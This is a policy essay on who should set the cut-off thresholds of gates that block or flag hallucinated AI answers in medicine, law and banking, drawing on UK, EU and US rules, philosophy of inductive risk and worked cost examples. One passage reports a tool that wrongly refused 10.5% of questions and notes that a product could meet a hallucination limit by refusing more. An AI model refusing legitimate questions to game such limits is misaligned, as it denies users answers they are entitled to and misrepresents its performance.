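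This conclusion comes from case studies and discussions with experts, and manufacturers don't have to follow it. The MHRA's first recommendation from the sandbox is to develop guidance on these plans, including which changes they may cover and when a change is significant. The report also recommends looking for ways to make somebody accountable for products with few or no device duties, since those products are outside the MHRA's remit. A separate body that has advised the regulator on new rules, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published its recommendations in September, which are also proposals.

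A British manufacturer that uses a change plan must state and justify its acceptance thresholds, and an approved body reviews them for higher-risk devices. A hospital that changes the threshold of an unregulated AI scribe needs no outside approval, although it should update its safety case.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the most explicit rule about thresholds. Article 9 requires the provider (developer) of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. These are acceptance thresholds, but a provider can hardly test a gate against them without also setting the gate's own threshold or a range for it.

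Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider has to state that level and the metrics in the instructions, which also have to cover known risks and human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The provider also has to monitor the system once it is in use.

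Deployers have to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. Suppose the instructions for a gate list a residual error rate of 1% at a threshold of 0.20. A hospital that moves the threshold to 0.40 can no longer rely on that figure, and if the instructions forbid the change, it breaches its duty to follow them. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Changes that the provider planned and documented in its original assessment don't count as substantial, so EU law also allows for change plans.

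These rules cover only some gates. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, triage emergency patients or help judges research and interpret the law. It doesn't include a bank's general chatbot or a law firm's research tool. Medical software is high-risk if it is a device that needs outside certification. Bristows see continuing uncertainty about how the EU will treat scribes under its device rules, so it is also unclear which scribes will be high-risk under the AI Act.

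The duties also come later than the Act first planned, which was 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices on either timetable, though the EU's separate device rules do. Without the postponement, the high-risk duties would already apply to credit-scoring systems.

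Once the Act's duties apply, the provider will have to define and justify acceptance thresholds. For most of the listed uses, the provider can assess its own compliance, but for medical devices an outside body will review the evidence. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the gate's cut-off, although the stated accuracy means little without it.

### The FDA and decision support

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

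The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Its earlier guidance favoured software that offers several options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA recommends explaining the software's logic, data and validation to users but doesn't ask for a hallucination threshold, and the guidance isn't binding.

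A gate doesn't fit well into this scheme. Showing a doctor the passages behind an answer helps her review it, but if the gate silently removes one of two treatment options, she can't review the one it removed. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot that gives patients treatment advice doesn't qualify. Software that only documents a visit generally doesn't need the exclusion, because its work is administrative and falls outside the device rules anyway.

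If a product is a medical device, its developer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for later changes together with the product. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the changes, includes a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol should include acceptance criteria that the developer sets in advance.

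Suppose a developer expects to replace the language model in a device twice a year. The plan could specify how many answers doctors will label each time, how the developer will choose the new threshold, and the minimum share of dangerous errors the detector must catch. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make these updates without a new application. If no threshold meets the criteria, the developer can't release the update under the plan.

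This is the clearest case of a regulator approving how a threshold may change. The FDA approves the method and the limits, but the developer still picks each new number. Nobody has to submit a threshold to the FDA for software that the law excludes from device rules.

### When the final check belongs to a professional

Some state laws make clinicians responsible for the final check. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records it creates and tell patients about its use. A stricter gate may leave fewer errors for the doctor to find, but she must still read every record, whatever score the gate gave it. Texas also used consumer law to dispute the hallucination rate that Pieces advertised, but the resulting settlement governs that company's advertising and doesn't set a threshold for its product.

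California has regulated AI-written messages to patients since January 2025. If a health provider uses generative AI to write a message with clinical information, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. An automated gate doesn't count as that review, so a clinic can't avoid the notice by raising its threshold.

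Lawyers have similar duties under professional rules. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association advises that lawyers remain responsible for work they produce with generative AI, and that how much they need to check it depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

The opinion allows something like a threshold. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many contracts. She may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool by comparing its summaries with a smaller set of contracts that she read herself. But the opinion doesn't specify how many she has to test or how many errors are acceptable. If she checks 30 contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, so nearly 100 of the next 1,000 summaries could be wrong. Nobody has to approve her decision to stop checking,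 but she may have to defend it if a client loses money.

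## Who should set thresholds

Current law mostly leaves the choice of threshold to the developer or deployer. Tests can show that 1% of released answers are wrong at one threshold and 2% at another. Whether 2% is acceptable is a judgement about harm that tests can't settle, because it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

Some statistical methods hide this judgement. One is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which for a gate is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At one threshold, the gate catches 90% of them and stops 10% of right answers, for an index of 0.80. At a stricter one, it catches 99% and stops 25%, for an index of 0.74. Someone using the index would choose the first threshold. But if letting a wrong answer through is 99 times as harmful as stopping a right one, and each stopped right answer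 counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 590 units at the first threshold and 287 at the second. If it is 9 times as harmful, the totals are 140 and 242, and the first threshold is better.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the Youden index as inconsistent with decision theory and calls for choosing thresholds by medical arguments instead. In its example, doctors perform advanced surgery if a tumour has at least a 10% chance of being malignant, so they accept up to nine operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Surgeons and patients can discuss whether nine is too many far more easily than they can discuss a Youden index of 0.80.

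Another habit is to use a cut-off of 0.5. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this as a convention without a clear principle behind it. For a gate, this cut-off would make sense only if a wrong dose were no worse than a missing one.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have debated since the 1940s whether experts can leave such judgements to others. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't:

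1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How sure the scientist needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be".

Rudner compares the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Evidence that is good enough for the buckles may be too weak for the drug. **Inductive risk** is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Releasing an answer through a gate resembles accepting the hypothesis that the answer is right, so whoever sets the threshold decides in advance, for every answer, how strong the evidence must be.

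*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) gave the main reply. In its example, tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will make the wrong decision for one of them. If the scientist applies the strictest standard to everyone, the vet loses a vaccine that was good enough. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should either report the probability and let each user decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

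Rudner had anticipated the first option. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and that accepting it also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, adds that experts take inductive risks before they report a result, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret findings. Decision-makers never see these choices, so they can't weigh them. Douglas also argues that because people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, scientists can't disclaim responsibility for the predictable consequences of their errors.

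A detector's scores depend on many choices by its developer, including what counts as an error. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 answers to calibrate a detector. Ten answers are plainly wrong, and another 20 contain a plausible inference, such as that a patient who takes metformin has diabetes. The error rate is 1% or 3%, depending on whether the developer told the reviewers to count inferences as errors. A hospital that sees only the detector's scores can't tell which rule the reviewers followed.

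### When the gate has to act first

Jeffrey's first option suits a gate that shows the reader a score and leaves the decision to her, but not one that blocks or deletes text. That kind of gate has already kept or removed a doubtful sentence by the time a doctor opens the note, so somebody has to decide beforehand which probabilities lead to which action.

A hospital could show every score and block nothing, but with 10,000 notes a day and 50 claims in each, its staff would have half a million scores a day to read. It would probably simplify the scores into colours, and a red, amber and green display needs two thresholds. Steele defends Rudner's conclusion partly on such grounds in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that advisers have to make value judgements because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

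Jeffrey's second option, a separate decision for each use, works for a gate. A hospital can set a stricter threshold for drug doses than for appointment times, and a stricter one for summaries that go to patients than for those a doctor reviews. His argument is therefore a good reason to reject a single threshold for every use, but somebody still has to set each one.

### Three parties with different costs

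Under the cost rule, a gate should release an answer only if its chance of being wrong is below W / (W + H), where H is the cost of a wrong answer and W the cost of a missing one. Suppose W is 1 for everyone, and that the parties differ on H as follows. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Party | Cost of a wrong answer (H) | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 9 | 10% |
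| Hospital | 99 | 1% |
| Patient | 199 | 0.5% |

The developer and the other two parties may agree that an answer has a 3% chance of being wrong. The developer would still release it and the other two would stop it, and more testing can't settle that disagreement.

The table shows the expected results under each party's limit for 1,000 hypothetical answers. Of these, 800 have a 0.2% chance of being wrong, 100 have a 0.7% chance, 70 have a 3% chance and 30 have a 20% chance.

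| Limit used | Wrong answers released | Right answers stopped | Cost to developer | Cost to hospital | Cost to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's (10%) | 4.4 | 24 | 64 | 460 | 900 |
| Hospital's (1%) | 2.3 | 92 | 113 | 320 | 550 |
| Patients' (0.5%) | 1.6 | 191 | 206 | 350 | 510 |

Each party does best under its own limit, but how much it loses under another party's limit varies widely. Patients' losses are only 8% higher under the hospital's limit than under their own, but 77% higher under the developer's. In this example, it matters much more to keep the choice away from a party whose losses differ greatly from the patients' than to find the exact value of H.

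The parties to real medical decisions also disagree about what to do. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether a short 14-year-old boy with no known growth disorder should get growth hormone. The doctor might weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against little or no gain in height. The boy might think a possible 2 cm is worth it, and the insurer and the drug company may disagree with both. Yu and colleagues use the case to ask whose values an AI model should follow when it makes a recommendation.

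A developer can leave that question to its customers by publishing results for several cost ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) takes this approach with predictive AI that helps decide whether to offer a donor kidney in the usual sequence or outside it. The researchers fixed seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9. Over that range, the probability needed to keep a kidney in the sequence falls from 91% to 10%.

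### The developer

The developer knows the detector best. It can test thousands of answers, examine how the scores vary and use the results for all its customers, which a deployer often can't do. Pesaranghader and Li note that a company using a closed model can calibrate the model's confidence only by adjusting the output, while a company using an open model has full control over the method.

But the developer bears little of the harm. If a wrong dose injures a patient, the developer's terms may leave the hospital liable, whereas a gate that blocks too many answers can quickly cost the developer sales. A scandal could instead make the developer far too cautious. In either case, its threshold would reflect its own commercial risk more than the patient's medical risk.

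The developer also can't know every use of its product, so one setting for all customers repeats the mistake Jeffrey described. At a minimum, the developer should disclose the setting. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) argues that setting a threshold is not a purely technical decision, and that a doctor, judge or manager who relies on the system should know about the threshold.

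### The hospital, law firm or bank

The deployer is well placed to set a separate threshold for each use because it knows facts that affect how much harm a wrong answer does, and the developer usually doesn't have them. For example, a hospital knows whether a pharmacist will check a dose before the patient takes it, and a law firm knows whether a memo is going to a colleague or to a court.

Many deployers lack the data and skill to set thresholds well. To promise an error rate of at most 1%, a deployer needs at least 299 labelled answers without a mistake, which a small clinic may never collect. Minutes of the National AI Commission, which advises the MHRA on new rules for healthcare AI, list healthcare providers' ability to monitor products after deployment among four main areas for discussion.

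A deployer also has interests of its own. A short-staffed hospital can shorten its review queue by loosening the threshold, although a wrong dose is just as dangerous to the patient as before. A bank that builds its own gate is both developer and deployer, so it may decide how serious each kind of error is and measure the errors without any outsider checking either.

### The doctor or lawyer

A professional knows things about the case that no general threshold can reflect. A doctor may know that her patient has one kidney and can't tolerate a dosing error, or that he lives alone and will get no treatment without an answer today. *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* points out that hospital doctors routinely balance the risks and benefits of uncertain decisions, but warns that they may not be able to tell how probable an AI's answer is.

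The main problem with leaving the threshold to individual professionals is that a doctor who sees neither the score nor the deleted text has nothing to base a threshold on. She also sees too few errors to learn how often they occur. If 0.58% of released answers are wrong and she reads 20 a day, she will read about one wrong answer every nine days, and she may well not notice the error. She can't calibrate a gate, though she could reasonably ask for a stricter setting for one patient.

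### When the nearest person takes the blame

Professionals can end up responsible for a threshold they didn't choose. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term **moral crumple zone** refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

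One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off pumps they should have left running. This made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters. Early news reports nevertheless blamed mainly human error.

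The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows how certification can have the same effect. Under US certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish argues that if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

A regulator could create the same problem by approving a gate on the condition that a doctor reviews every note. Suppose the gate deletes a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague later prescribes penicillin. The gate worked as designed and the doctor reviewed the note, but she couldn't have seen the deletion. If nobody kept a log of deleted text, an investigator would find only her signature on an incomplete note.

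Elish's evidence comes mainly from the US and covers how the public assigns blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. People may be less likely to blame the computer for an invented sentence in a clinical note, because the sentence stays on the page and, in hindsight, looks like something the doctor should have caught.

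### The regulator

A regulator can stop developers and hospitals from competing by lowering their standards, and it can require evidence that a single hospital couldn't obtain. At an MHRA workshop in February 2025, participants suggested setting acceptable hallucination rates before approval and monitoring them afterwards. They also wanted manufacturers to disclose their products' hallucination and omission rates, and the conditions that make such errors more likely. The workshop's findings are not MHRA policy.

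Some participants proposed sorting uses into three groups. A language model would always need human oversight where errors could be severe. It could draft and summarise clinical documents under close supervision, and it would have the most freedom in low-risk work, such as administration and patient engagement. Patient engagement shows how broad categories can mislead, because it includes messages about both parking and insulin, and patients are less able than doctors to catch a wrong dose.

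A minimum standard also has to limit wrongful refusals, because a developer could otherwise meet a limit on hallucinations by making its product refuse more questions. The first version of SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations in its tests but wrongly refused 10.5% of questions.

The other difficulty is that regulation is slow. The British government announced the National Commission in September 2025. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) came out in October 2026, and Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations. It still has to put them into practice. A developer may replace its model several times in that time, so a regulator is better suited to setting limits and test methods than to choosing each threshold.

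### Patients and clients

The people who bear the harm rarely have a say in the threshold. Public consultations have covered regulation more generally. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety. Digital Watch's *MHRA report highlights public priorities for AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports support for monitoring, human oversight and clear accountability. These respondents chose to take part and may not be typical. Their responses also don't show how many missing answers they would accept to avoid one wrong answer.

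Researchers could ask that directly. Yu and colleagues describe the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living in poorer health for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. For a gate, the choice could be between no answer and an answer with a chance p of being wrong. When the person has no preference, the two expected costs are equal, so p is that person's limit under the cost rule, and nobody has to estimate H and W separately. A patient who has no preference at p = 0.5% considers a wrong answer 199 times as bad as a missing one.

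Yu and colleagues warn that such interviews take time, that the wording can change people's answers, and that a group's average may not suit an individual in it. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.5% and 1%. Individual limits would also be hard to apply to a clinical note, because many doctors may read it over the years. A patient could, however, choose a stricter setting for her own chatbot.

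Patients can also influence the choice less directly. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposed label that would show how an AI tool behaves in test cases that depend on values. The label could show, for example, that a tool's choices match those of most insurers but not most patients. A similar label for a gate could list its threshold and the cost ratio it implies.

### Dividing the decisions

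No party has the knowledge, the independence and the stake in the outcome to make every decision alone. The MHRA workshop called for developers and users to share responsibility for monitoring, but shared duties are easy to neglect. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody clearly answers for it. Each decision therefore needs one party with the final word. A possible division for a hospital is:

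| Decision | Who would make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How bad a wrong answer is compared with a missing one | The hospital, with a panel of patients and clinicians | They know the use and bear the harm |
| Whether the error rates are proven | An outside assessor, using the developer's tests and a sample from the hospital | The developer knows the detector but shouldn't grade itself |
| Whether a change can go ahead | The hospital's clinical safety officer, within the regulator's limits | A change can suit one hospital and not another |
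| Whether to stop use | The hospital, the developer or the regulator, each acting alone | Each may learn of a danger before the others |

Suppose the regulator allows at most 2% errors in answers about doses, and the hospital's panel sets a limit of 1%. The developer then releases a new model, and the assessor finds that its error rate could be as high as 1.8%. The new version meets the regulator's limit but not the hospital's. If the developer could install it automatically, the panel's choice would have no effect. Under this division, the safety officer can keep the old version or ask for a stricter threshold and a new test.

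One party should have the final say on thresholds, but more than one should be able to stop the system, because waiting for agreement could leave a dangerous gate running. Restarting should require the hospital's approval and new evidence. Stopping also has drawbacks, so the hospital needs a manual procedure that staff have practised. The model must be stopped along with the gate, since switching off only the gate would release every answer unchecked.

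This arrangement would be expensive. A large hospital group could afford a panel and an assessor, but a clinic with three doctors could not. Small deployers could share both through a regional body or a professional association, though the shared threshold would fit each of them less closely. Law firms could do something similar through a bar association, with clients on the panel.

Deciding who sets the threshold doesn't determine who is liable when it fails. The National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare. Elish's cases suggest that whoever controlled a decision should be liable for it. A doctor who ignored a clear warning would be liable for that decision, and a hospital that loosened the threshold to save staff time would be liable for the extra errors. If the developer's gate deleted an allergy from a note and left no trace,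 the developer would be liable, even though the doctor signed the note.
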